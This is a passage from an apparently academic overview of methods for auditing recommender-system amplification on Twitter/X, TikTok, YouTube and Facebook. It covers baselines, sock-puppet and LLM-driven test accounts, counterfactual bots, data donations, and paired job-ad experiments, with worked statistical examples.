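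The remaining baseline is a ranking by a different objective. Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about the top ten posts in their ranked and chronological feeds, then built a third feed from the posts each user most wanted to see. Twitter's ranking had selected posts that were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed. The third feed contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents, though it may also have favoured views that users already held. This baseline comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of the deployed objective, if both objectives rank the same candidates.

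| Baseline | What the comparison can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | The effect of replacing a simple feed of followed accounts | Frequent posters gain, and past recommendations affect whom people follow |
| Random | Whether the feed differs from the catalogue | The catalogue may itself be full of harmful items |
| Popularity | How far the feed departs from what everyone sees | Earlier recommendations helped make items popular |
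| No personalisation | What users would get by opting out | Platforms can choose different replacement orders |
| Alternative objective | What a particular change of goal would do | The result depends on the alternative and the candidates |

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) defines amplification without comparing feeds. In its model, a topic is amplified if the people who consume it are systematically those who get little value from it. This definition fits many worries about recommenders better than a comparison with chronological order does, but an auditor would have to find out what users value.

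An audit can start without a baseline for some harms. Lum and Lazovich suggest tracking how many people see overtly harmful content, since any exposure to it is undesirable. If a feed shows self-harm videos to thousands of teenagers, a regulator has reason to act even if a chronological feed would have shown just as many. The regulator needs a baseline to determine whether the ranking is responsible for the exposure.

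### Twitter's experiment with a chronological group

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a random 4% of accounts with the ranked feed. They counted a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second. They then measured reach amplification, adjusting for the groups' different sizes. The main analysis covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020.

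In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream party on the right more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

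When the researchers measured politicians individually, they found no significant association between party and amplification. Both results can be true because a party's amplification also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians in one party reach the same 100 people in chronological feeds, and each reaches 200 in ranked feeds. Each politician's amplification is 100%. The party's amplification is also 100% if both now reach the same 200 people, but 300% if they reach separate groups of 200. A party can therefore gain more than its rival even if the individual politicians in both parties have the same amplification.

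The results also depended on how news outlets were classified. The team used two published ratings of media bias. Under one, the ranking appeared to amplify partisan outlets on both sides more than centrist ones, and those on the right slightly more than those on the left. Under the other, partisan left outlets received unusually little amplification, at 10.5%.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most outsiders can obtain, but the two groups were not fully separate. Users with the chronological feed saw posts that users with the ranked feed had retweeted, which probably made the measured differences too small. They also still received algorithmic search results and suggestions of accounts to follow. Twitter used the experiment to improve its ranking, so the system under study kept changing. The results describe Twitter in 2020. Huszár and colleagues did not establish why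 the ranking favoured the right.

### How the design of an audit changes its findings

In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) built a simulated platform to test how much such results depend on the auditor's choices. They trained their models to predict whether a user would like or retweet a particular post. The training data came from data donations, in which users give researchers their own platform records or a recording of their feed. Through a browser add-on, 739 Twitter users had donated more than 16.7 million displayed posts, along with 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets.

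The researchers then simulated feeds for 6,363 real accounts, sampled from a database of French political discussion on Twitter. In the simulation, each account logged in once a day for 15 days. The platform collected posts from the previous 18 hours by accounts the user followed, then ordered them once by time and once by the sum of the predicted probabilities of a like and a retweet. Both feeds contained the same pool of posts, so comparing them isolated the effect of ranking, which the comparison on X could not do.

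The effect of ranking on the age of posts depended heavily on how many accounts a user followed. For users who followed between 10 and 100 accounts, the median post was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. With a realistic spread of accounts followed, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. Following more accounts makes more posts available to rank, so the ranked feed can differ more from the newest posts. Three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, but the automated accounts in one earlier audit followed fewer than 60. Such an audit is likely to understate how much ranking changes most people's feeds.

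Short sessions have the opposite effect. In the top ten posts, author diversity was 40.0% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. With session lengths taken from the donated data (median 30 posts), it was 29.8% lower. The gap narrows because anyone who scrolls far enough will reach most of the same posts in either order. Automated accounts involve many other design choices, but these two alone can shift a result in either direction.

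### Whose feed the average describes

In the simulation, the ranking showed posts by far-right members of parliament (MPs) 69.6% more often across all users than chronological order did, and the right gained more than the left, which at first seemed to confirm the finding from Twitter. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided the users by political leaning, they found that the ranking mostly favoured MPs whose views were close to the user's own. Far-left users saw 42.2% more posts by Communist MPs and 30.8% fewer by MPs from the centrist party LREM.

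A ranking that treats both political sides identically can still amplify one side more across the whole population. Suppose 60 right-leaning and 40 left-leaning users each see ten posts from their own side and two from the other in a chronological feed. A ranked feed instead shows everyone 50% more posts from their own side and 20% fewer from the other. Showings of right-wing posts rise from 680 to 964, or 42%, and those of left-wing posts from 520 to 696, or 34%. The right gains more only because it has more users. A population-wide tilt is therefore poor evidence that a platform has written a political preference into its objective.

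In one exception to the pattern of amplifying congenial MPs, far-left users also saw more posts from some far-right MPs, with amplification reaching 102.4%. Those MPs shared the users' hostility to elites, so they were closer to the users than their positions on the left–right scale would indicate. The results also depended on the choice of measure. The ranking reduced by 9.7% the number of far-left users who saw any post from MPs of the far-left party La France insoumise, but increased total showings of those posts to far-left users by 34.4%.

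The simulation is better evidence about audit methods than about Twitter. It had no feedback loop, since each day's feed was independent of the last. Its score weighted likes and retweets equally and ignored the other actions that Twitter predicted. It also left out Twitter's hand-written rules and posts from outside the user's network. Its amplification of French MPs ranged from 11.8% to 107.8%, while Twitter's own researchers had found figures above 100%, up to 153.1%.

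The results from X also suggest that congeniality is not always the explanation. Morosini and colleagues found that the "For You" feed amplified right-leaning posts by 22.3% for left-leaning accounts and 24.5% for right-leaning ones. A ranking that only favoured each user's own side would not amplify right-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts. An average across all accounts would not show that the two groups' figures were similar. The accounts were new and an AI model chose their actions, so the figures may differ for established users.

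Averages can also hide who bears a harm. The 39.2% amplification of toxic posts on X combined a rise of 80.3% for left-leaning accounts with no significant change for right-leaning ones. The problem is worse when the group at risk is small. Suppose 2% of a platform's users are in a personal crisis, and self-harm videos make up 10% of their feeds but 0.1% of everyone else's. The average feed would then contain only 0.3%. An audit would have to sample the people in crisis separately, or it would probably miss them.

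## Auditing with automated accounts

An auditor outside the platform can open accounts and control what they do, but can't change the platform's ranking weights or repair its logs. Researchers call these accounts sock puppets. A program usually runs each one and imitates a particular kind of user.

### From persona to comparison

The auditor starts by writing a persona, a description of a user exact enough for a program to follow. A persona for a young adult in a personal crisis might be a 19-year-old who watches every video about sadness or depression to the end and skips everything else. A second persona, for comparison, might be a 19-year-old who does the same with cooking videos.

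The auditor then creates accounts that match in everything except the trait under study. In this case they would share a declared age, country, device type and hours of use. The trait can be a behaviour, such as watching a particular topic, or a declared detail, such as age. Morosini and colleagues warn against varying both at once. If the "older" accounts also follow a different script, the auditor can't tell whether the platform responded to their age or their behaviour.

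New accounts have no history, so the auditor trains them on chosen videos. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Pirwani Dar and Nithyanand (2024) trained each account on 32 videos. The accounts then browse while a program records everything the platform shows them, including the videos they skip. Matched accounts should browse at the same time because the supply of videos keeps changing. Chandio and colleagues kept theirs synchronized to within a few seconds.

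Finally, the auditor labels the recorded videos, preferably without knowing which account received them, and compares the personas.

### Twins, repeats and label errors

Two accounts that behave identically will get different feeds, because recommenders make some random choices and platforms run A/B tests. To measure this noise, the auditor runs at least two identical accounts, called twins, for each persona. A difference between personas counts as evidence only if it exceeds the difference between twins.

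Suppose self-harm videos make up 14% and 10% of the feeds of two distressed accounts, and 7% and 5% of the feeds of two cookery accounts. Twins, the accounts that share a persona, differ by 4 and 2 points, or 3 on average. Pairing each distressed account with each cookery account gives differences of 7, 9, 3 and 5 points, or 6 on average, so feeds differ more between personas than between twins. If the cookery accounts had received 12% and 8%, the average difference would have been 3 points between personas and 4 between twins, and the auditor would have found no evidence that persona affected the feeds.

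Four accounts, two per persona, are still too few. If the persona made no difference, the distressed accounts would have the two highest figures one time in six. With four accounts per persona, they would have the four highest only one time in 70. Repeating the audit with new accounts is a better check than recording the same accounts for more days, because each day's feed depends on the previous days' feeds.

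Twins can't reveal labelling errors, because the errors affect both of them. The auditor therefore has to check a sample of labels by hand for each persona. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of self-harm videos in every feed. It wrongly flags 2% of the other videos in the cookery feeds, but 6% in the distressed feeds, where many harmless videos are sad. The true share is then

(flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (0.90 − false-alarm rate)

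The classifier's averages of 12% and 6% correspond to true shares of 7.1% and 4.5%, so errors in its labels account for more than half of the 6-point gap.

### Choices that change the result

Chandio and colleagues tested how much YouTube's recommendations depend on decisions that auditors often make for convenience. Their accounts started from one video and followed recommendations for ten steps along five different paths. In each experiment, the researchers changed one decision and compared the resulting difference in recommendations with the difference between identical accounts.

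The last video an account watched before recording began affected its recommendations more than its training did. After subtracting the difference between identical accounts, switching that video from an obscure one to a popular one changed the average view count of the recommendations by 1.5 to 2.9 million, while switching all 32 training videos changed it by only 0.8 to 1.8 million. An auditor could train an account on videos about depression for hours, then start recording from a pop song and miss much of the effect. Recommendations averaged 13.7 million views after the first video and 6.0 million ten steps down, so an audit that follows long chains will find more obscure material.

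The researchers also tested two other shortcuts. They found no significant difference between logged-in accounts and browsers that only kept YouTube's cookies, or between accounts that watched all, half, a quarter or a tenth of each training video. But these comparisons used only four sets of recommendations for each option, and the estimates were imprecise. For the change from half to a quarter, the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views, so the test could have missed a sizeable effect. Watching even a tenth of a long video may also be enough for YouTube to count a view.

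Clearing a YouTube account's history changed its recommendations, so auditors may be able to reuse accounts. However, Chandio and colleagues did not check whether YouTube keeps other data about the accounts.

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to repeat two earlier audits. In their tests, watching a video of interest four times strongly affected later recommendations, while watching only part of it had little effect. The earlier audits had found no significant gain from watching more than 75% of a video. One possible reason for the difference is a flaw in the earlier work, in which some accounts watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of the others.

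The noise between identical accounts had also grown. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags on videos shown to two identical accounts, dividing the number of shared hashtags by the number of distinct ones. The average similarity was 10%, compared with 35% in an earlier audit. The same paper reports 25% to 38% for the control accounts in its location test, so the figure is not very stable. Still, a single pair of accounts is weak evidence when identical accounts can receive such different feeds.

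In the earlier audits, following a creator had affected the feed most, but in early 2025 viewing time did. The researchers used data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The records listed nearly all the videos the accounts had watched, but for most accounts they contained no likes or follows. Likes and follows were also missing from the records of ordinary accounts used only through the website. Following may have seemed to have a weaker effect because TikTok never registered it, rather than because TikTok had changed its recommender.

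The choice of measure could also make location look either decisive or moderately important in the same data. By the strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds in other countries were mostly about a tenth as similar to American feeds as the American feeds were to each other. A looser measure counted two videos as similar if they had any hashtag in common, even in part. By that measure, similarity was 80% to 90% among the American accounts and around 65% for most comparisons involving other countries.

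TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. A platform may also treat suspected test accounts differently without banning them, which an auditor would find hard to detect. Accounts that the platform doesn't suspect can still be unrepresentative, for instance because they follow too few people. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, this made ranking appear less influential.

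Mosnar and colleagues could not tell how much of the change since the earlier audits came from TikTok's recommender and how much from its content, because the earlier teams had not published the videos their accounts received. One team's code was incomplete and the other's was no longer available. An auditor who wants to check later whether a platform has fixed a problem needs to keep both the videos and the code.

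### Advertising to minors on TikTok

Article 28(2) of the DSA forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling. The law counts content as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so endorsements that influencers are paid to make are not covered. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok matches both kinds of advertising to minors' interests.

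The audit paired accounts with declared ages of 16 or 17 with accounts with declared ages of 20 or 21. Each pair had the same gender, a German internet address and one interest: beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. The small age gap was meant to limit differences in taste between generations. During a day of training, each account searched for its topic until it had watched 25 relevant videos or considered 51. The accounts then browsed for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. A language model read each video's description, and if the topic matched, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped it.

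A second model labelled the recorded videos, using three frames from each. It sorted them into four categories: formal ads, which the law covers; commercial videos that creators had labelled as such; commercial videos they had not labelled; and videos with no commercial purpose. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand. One agreed with the model's category for 90.3% of them and the other for 88.5%. They dropped politics from the analysis because the politics feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and disputes in Pakistani politics, which were hard for both the model and the researchers to label.

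The remaining six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were commercial. Solarova and colleagues measured profiling as the share of an account's ads that matched its interest, minus the share of ads on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

| Account | Formal ads matching its interest | Profiling effect | Other commercial videos matching its interest | Profiling effect |
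|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 | −23.8 | 136 of 148 | +86.3 |
| Fitness, minor | None shown | – | 40 of 45 | +83.7 |
| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 | +33.3 | 41 of 44 | +93.2 |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 | +16.4 | 154 of 240 | +60.5 |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 | +10.4 | 214 of 233 | +67.2 |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 | +14.4 | 82 of 93 | +87.3 |

The minors received 28 formal ads in total and the adults 515. Twenty-eight ads are too few to show much about profiling of minors, but the results are consistent with TikTok obeying Article 28(2). The other commercial videos shown to minors matched their interests far more closely, with effects at least five times as large as those for formal ads shown to adults. Creators had not labelled 223 of these 237 videos.

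The audit had only one account for each age and interest, so it could not show how much the feeds of two identical accounts would differ. This hardly matters for the profiling of other commercial videos, where the effect was very large for all three interests and much too large for labelling errors to explain. It does matter for smaller differences. Commercial content made up 26% of the beauty-loving minor's feed and 23% of the adult's, and two identical accounts might have differed by as much. The paper's significance tests treat each ad as independent evidence, although all the ads in a row of the table came from one account, so the tests make the results look more certain than they are.

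The large effects also do not show that TikTok targets minors with advertising as such. An account that likes every beauty video and skips the rest will get a feed full of beauty videos, so the commercial videos in it will mostly be about beauty too, even if the recommender has no information about which videos are commercial. Comparing the commercial and non-commercial videos in the same feed would show whether commercial content gets any extra targeting. The distinction matters little to Solarova and colleagues' legal argument, since the minors received advertising that matched their interests either way.

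### Accounts run by AI agents

Few people like every post on one topic and skip everything else. To get more varied behaviour from their accounts on X, Morosini and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to choose whether each account would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The model based each choice on the post and the account's persona. The researchers wrote 14 personas, using US census data for traits such as age and education, and the Pew Research Center's descriptions of political types for opinions. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on the "For You" feed and half on the "Following" feed.

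The design separates what a user does from what the platform can see about that user. All accounts with the same persona had the same instructions, but some showed X a different age, gender or location. X could learn the age from the birth date given at registration, and could infer gender from the display name and location from the internet address. The plan was for 20 accounts in each combination of persona and condition, far more twins than most audits have. The paper's summary gives the planned total of 1,120 accounts, but failures in X's verification process reduced the number that ran to 826.

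Averaged over all personas, the displayed traits had little effect. The "For You" feed added 0.8 percentage points more toxic posts when a persona was older, and 1.6 points fewer polarising posts when its location was more urban. Neither result remained significant after correction for the 18 tests run. Effects on individual personas went in both directions and partly cancelled out. Of 252 such effects, 26 were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about 13. Joint tests also showed more variation than chance would explain for all six types of content measured. X therefore seems to respond to these traits, but the audit doesn't reliably show for which users.

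The researchers checked how realistically the agents behaved. The agents liked 5.8% of posts, ignored 37.1% and opened the replies to 57.1%. They followed an author only 13 times in more than 243,000 decisions. The agents were instructed to act on at least one post in five, and they acted on about 63%. This rate barely varied with the age, gender or location an account displayed. Accounts ran for a median of 12 days, and those in one condition did not drop out sooner than those in another.

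These checks show that the groups were comparable, but none compared the agents with real users, so we can't tell whether the agents behaved like people. The agents opened the replies to more than half of all posts, which seems unusual. The model judged each post without memory of the previous ones, so repeated posts on a subject could not reduce an agent's interest in it.

Morosini and colleagues reply that the agents need only behave consistently, and realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds. This is a good defence of the comparisons between ages, genders and locations, since a quirk that adds the same amount to every group's result cancels out when the groups are compared. The defence is weaker for the finding that the "For You" feed amplified toxic posts by 39.2%. If GPT-4o opens the replies to angry posts more often than people do, X may have learned to show the agents more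 angry posts.

### Amnesty International's tests of TikTok

The human rights organisation Amnesty International has directly tested for the kind of harm in the self-harm scenario. Its *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) describes an automated account, posing as a 13-year-old, that watches and rewatches videos about suicidal thoughts. Amnesty International puts the number of automated accounts at more than 30, while *TikTok’s Role in Youth Mental Health* (2023), by its research partner AI Forensics, puts it at 40. People also ran one account by hand in each of Kenya, the Philippines and the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *TikTok Accused Of Encouraging Suicide Amongst Teens*.

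In the accounts run by hand, more than half of the videos in the feeds concerned mental health struggles after 3 to 20 minutes, according to EDRi's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed risks pushing children and young people towards harmful*. Within an hour, the feeds contained several videos that romanticised, normalised or encouraged suicide.

Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes how the organisation repeated the exercise in France that year, with help from two researchers at Northeastern University on the automated part. The news aggregator Particle News reports that three accounts registered as 13-year-olds received mostly mental health videos within 15 to 20 minutes, and that two of them received videos expressing suicidal thoughts after about 45 minutes. It also reports that twelve automated accounts showed the same tendency, but less strongly.

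One hand-run account per country is too few to show whether the range from 3 to 20 minutes reflects the country, the tester or chance. Human testers also make many small decisions about what to linger on, and they know what they are looking for. The weaker result from the automated accounts in France may mean that these decisions increased the effect, or that the programs imitated an interested teenager badly. The category "mental health struggles" is also broad enough to include a supportive video about anxiety, so finding that more than half the feed fell into it does not show that more than half was harmful.

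TikTok objected that the French method produced a predetermined outcome. The objection has some force against the overall share of mental health videos, because a recommender that responds to viewing will show more of what an account watches. It is much weaker against the videos about suicide, because a platform can respond to a child's interest in sad videos without recommending ones about suicide, and a regulator may want to keep those from a 13-year-old whatever the child has watched. But the tests can't show how many teenagers behave as the accounts did, so they can't show how many receive such feeds.

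### What automated accounts can attribute

In the earlier notation, where exposure is H = f(O, T, D, U), automated accounts change only U, or the traits a user displays. The objective, the training process and the platform's data stay as they are, and the auditor sees none of them. The result is

f(O, T, D, U′) − f(O, T, D, U)

which is the response of the whole system to a different user. With enough twins and good labels, an auditor can establish that response as a matter of cause and effect, because the auditor decided how the accounts would differ. The size of the response applies to the behaviour in the script, which is why some auditors use counterfactual bots that start from real users' histories.

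A recommender's response to automated accounts does not by itself show why the system behaves as it does. If the distressed accounts receive more self-harm videos than the cookery accounts, the cause could be the ranking weights, a prediction the model learned wrongly or faulty logs. Adding more twin accounts would measure the gap more precisely but would not help identify the cause, because the recommender uses the same weights, model and logs for all of them.

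Automated accounts can sometimes narrow down which part of a platform is responsible. In the TikTok advertising audit, formal ads came through the advertising system and other commercial videos came through the ordinary feed. The strong profiling of minors appeared in the commercial videos from the feed, so an investigator should look first at the feed's recommender. Finding out whether its objective, training or data is responsible would require changing one of them.

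## Separating the algorithm's part from users' own choices

Automated accounts follow a script, but real users choose what to watch, so an auditor who studies real users has to separate their choices from the recommender's influence. Suppose extremist videos make up 20% of what someone watched last month. The recommender may have filled the person's feed with them, or the person may have picked them out of a much milder feed. The viewing record would look the same in both cases because it lists only what the person watched, not what the recommender offered. A recording of the feed would not settle the question either, because the recommender chose those videos based partly on what the person had watched before.

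Bot audits of YouTube and studies of its real users seemed to conflict. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* describes audits in which bots blindly followed recommendations and received increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false videos. But studies of real users' browsing found that recommendations were not the main route to extreme videos, and that people often reached them from other websites.

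### The amplification paradox

The researchers call this conflict the amplification paradox, and they built a simulation to show how both findings could be true. It has 600 users, whose politics range from far left to far right, and 600 items on five political topics. Each user assigns a value to each item, and centrist items appeal to many users while far-left and far-right items appeal to few. For each user, the recommender finds the ten users with the most similar histories and scores items by how many of those ten consumed them. It then offers 20 items the user has not seen.

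Users first chose items by preference, which gave the recommender histories to learn from. The researchers then erased one user's history at a time and restarted that user with a single item. When the user picked at random from the recommendations, as a bot might, exposure to far-left and far-right items grew regardless of the starting item. For users who started with a far-right item, far-right items rose from about 13% to about 17% of recommendations after 20 steps. When users instead favoured items they valued, they did not consume a larger amount of extreme material than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

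A bot and a person can choose extreme videos at very different rates from the same recommendations. Suppose 4 of 20 recommended videos are extreme. A bot that picks at random will choose an extreme one 20% of the time. A person who finds each extreme video a tenth as appealing as each of the others will choose one about 2% of the time (0.4 ÷ 16.4). The recommender also learns from that person's choices, which makes it less likely to recommend extreme videos to similar people.

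The researchers compare their model to an "existence proof". They ran it with one set of parameters, and it shows that the two findings are compatible, not that YouTube works this way. The simulated users' tastes never change, so the model can't represent someone whose tastes gradually shift because of recommendations. Still, it gives auditors good reason not to assume that a person would follow the same path as a bot that clicks blindly.

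### Replaying real people's histories

To separate preference from recommendation, an auditor needs to compare what a person chooses to watch with what the same person would watch by following recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used bots to produce both paths in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They started from the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans, which the research firm Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022, and ran the bots in early 2023.

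The study used 125 "focal users", each with a history of 120 videos. Of these, 32 had watched almost only centrist channels, and 93 came from the group that watched the most far-right material. That group accounted for 1.12% of all histories, so a simple random sample would have contained almost none of its members.

For each focal user, four bots watched the first 60 of that person's videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. A control bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. Including repeats, which allowed for differences between identical accounts, the experiment produced 1,304 sequences of videos.

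Each video received the partisan score of its channel, negative for the left and positive for the right. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counted as far right. The researchers then defined preference by subtraction:

preference = score of the control bot's videos − score of the recommendation-following bot's videos

If the control bot's videos average 0.20 and the other bot's average 0.12, the preference is 0.08, meaning the person went further right than the recommendations alone would have taken them. A negative preference would mean the recommendations led further right than the person went.

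| How the bot chose | Estimated preference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Top sidebar video | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are positive, so following recommendations led to more moderate viewing than people's own choices did. The direction of this effect is more certain than its exact size, because each estimate is the intercept of a regression that also includes the step in the sequence and the mix of videos in the first 60, and its size depends on how the researchers coded those variables. The gap was small for centrists and widened by 0.002 to 0.003 with each additional far-right video in the first 60. It did not change as the bots went deeper into the recommendations, which is evidence against a steady shift towards extremes. A separate experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

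Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly recommendations change when a person's viewing does. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. The sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist's within roughly 30 more videos. The homepage changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 centrist ones. A longer far-right history of 120 videos slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

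### What the subtraction leaves out

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' preferences mainly determine what they watch. The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the control bot replays the history of someone who was using YouTube and probably clicked on some of its recommendations. That history therefore doesn't show what the person would have watched without recommendations.

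Recommendations can be moderate on average and still include a harmful item. Suppose a sidebar lists 29 mild videos and one extreme video, and a person clicks on the extreme one. A bot that picks at random will usually pick a mild one, so the subtraction will count the difference as the person's preference, even though the person would never have searched for the extreme video and would not have seen it without the recommender.

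Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the person's tastes, and replaying their history can't remove that influence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that data collected under one recommender does not directly reveal what a user's preferences would have been under a different one from the start. The bots therefore show only what this person, with their current tastes, would see if they left every choice to YouTube.

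The recommender may also harm a minority of users even though its average effect is moderating. The regressions explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in the preference gap, so individual paths differed greatly from the average. The most extreme group contained just 17 histories. Paul's *Popular Science* article, *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, quotes other researchers' warning that even low levels of amplification can do damage across YouTube's user base, which includes about 247 million Americans.

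The experiment covered only desktop viewing, and the bots compressed months of activity into two or three days. It also came after YouTube's 2019 changes to reduce recommendations of borderline content, so it can't show whether earlier critics of the site were wrong.

### Later experiments

More recent work has tested whether recommendations change people's views, which bots can't show. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Some chose from lists in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, and others chose from balanced lists. The slanted lists changed what people watched but had no detectable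 polarising effect on their attitudes. This makes it less likely that a single session creates the preferences that Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured. The experiments could not rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

Other researchers have tried to make bots choose as a particular person would, instead of replaying a fixed list. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, trained AI agents on recordings of two people using short-video apps. Over 800 videos on the Chinese platform Bilibili, the number of content categories in the agents' feeds fell by 20% for one persona and 40% for the other. A feed narrows whenever a recommender learns what an account likes, so the fall does not show that Bilibili narrowed the feeds more than the two people would have wanted.

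The researchers then reversed each agent's tastes, so that it lingered on what it would previously have skipped. For one persona on Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of the feed to 6.25%. The other persona's feed changed much less on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, than on Bilibili. These comparisons had no control account that kept its original tastes, so some of the change may be ordinary drift. The agents also imitated people only roughly. For one of the two people, the agent's predictions of viewing time were off by an average of 5.1 seconds, slightly more than that person's median viewing time of 5.0 seconds.

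### Donated viewing records

Data donation avoids the need to imitate users, because the records come from real people. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) used this method partly because accounts made by researchers may lack the authenticity, diversity and history of real ones. The 347 TikTok users who donated their records had obtained them under EU data protection law.

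Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used these records to estimate how much of a feed TikTok personalises. They analysed the first 1,000 videos of each of 220 users and labelled a video as personalised if it was related to the user's earlier behaviour in any of seven ways. For example, it might share a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos the user had liked, or come from the same creator as a recent video the user had watched to the end.

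Some videos will match by chance, so the researchers made a baseline by shuffling videos between users. They labelled 20% of the shuffled videos as personalised, compared with a little over 50% of the real ones. For five bots that behaved at random, the figure was 31%. Allowing for the 20% noise, Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that TikTok personalised 30% to 50% of the videos. A slightly different correction, which assumes that every personalised video matches and that 20% of the others match by chance, gives 37.5% for a total of 50% (0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is within that range.

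Nobody outside TikTok knows which videos it personalised, so the researchers could not check their labels. The labels also make it hard to tell which behaviour drives personalisation. Users with the most "personalised" feeds had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for those with the least, and the researchers concluded that likes and follows mattered most. But they had used likes and follows to decide which videos to label as personalised, so people who liked more videos would tend to score higher even if their likes did not affect what TikTok recommended.

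People who donate their records may differ from those who don't, and dropping the 127 donors with fewer than 1,000 videos removed the lightest users. Suppose TikTok personalises 50% of the feed for heavy users and 20% for everyone else. If heavy users are 20% of the population but 60% of the donors, the average will be 38% in the donated records but 26% in the population. An auditor who knows the proportion of heavy users in the population can reweight the sample, but can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

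The donated records also listed only video identifiers, and the researchers could not retrieve details for about 0.8 million of the 4.9 million videos because they had been deleted or the accounts were private. If harmful videos are more likely to disappear, this kind of audit will undercount them. Both distortions come from how the auditor's data was collected.

Data donation is most useful for reaching people whom a general sample would miss. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) examined 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. TikTok delivered 4,343% more "toxic" eating-disorder videos, similar to pro-anorexia material, to those with eating disorders. This difference combines the recommender's influence with the users' own, since people with eating disorders may seek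 out such videos or linger on them. The study analysed "likes" separately from delivery, which helps a little to distinguish the two influences, but a person can watch a video repeatedly without liking it.

Some of these users may have been looking for help. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, studied the records of 42 people with eating disorders, recruited through support organisations and among psychology students. Those who received more videos about recovery also received more that promoted eating disorders, with a rank correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for how much TikTok they watched. TikTok may respond to an interest in recovery by showing harmful videos as well, or the same people may have wanted both. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

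### Job adverts with equal qualifications

Platforms also use recommenders to decide who sees which advert. If a job advert reaches more men than women, the advertiser may have targeted men, more men may have been online, or rival advertisers may have paid more to reach women. The men may also have been better qualified, which matters because US law allows employers to favour qualified people.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, controlled for audience and competition by running adverts in pairs. One pair offered delivery jobs requiring similar qualifications, one at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and the other at Instacart, where more than half were women. Both adverts ran at the same time, with neutral words and pictures, for the same audience of roughly equal numbers of men and women. The audience and the competition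 would affect both adverts equally, so a difference in the proportion of men and women shown each one would have to come from the platform's delivery system.

The researchers tested the difference with the statistic

Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the proportions of women among those who saw each advert, s is the proportion for both adverts together, and n₁ and n₂ are how many times the platform showed each one. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant. If women were 46% of one audience and 40% of the other, Z would be 3.8 with 2,000 showings of each advert, but 1.7 with 400.

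The researchers tested three pairs of jobs on three audiences each. On Facebook, all nine tests found a significant skew that matched the existing imbalance between the employers. On LinkedIn, only one test found a significant skew, which was just past the threshold and in the opposite direction to the one expected. However, some of the LinkedIn adverts were shown only 350 to 520 times, so the tests could have missed a modest skew.

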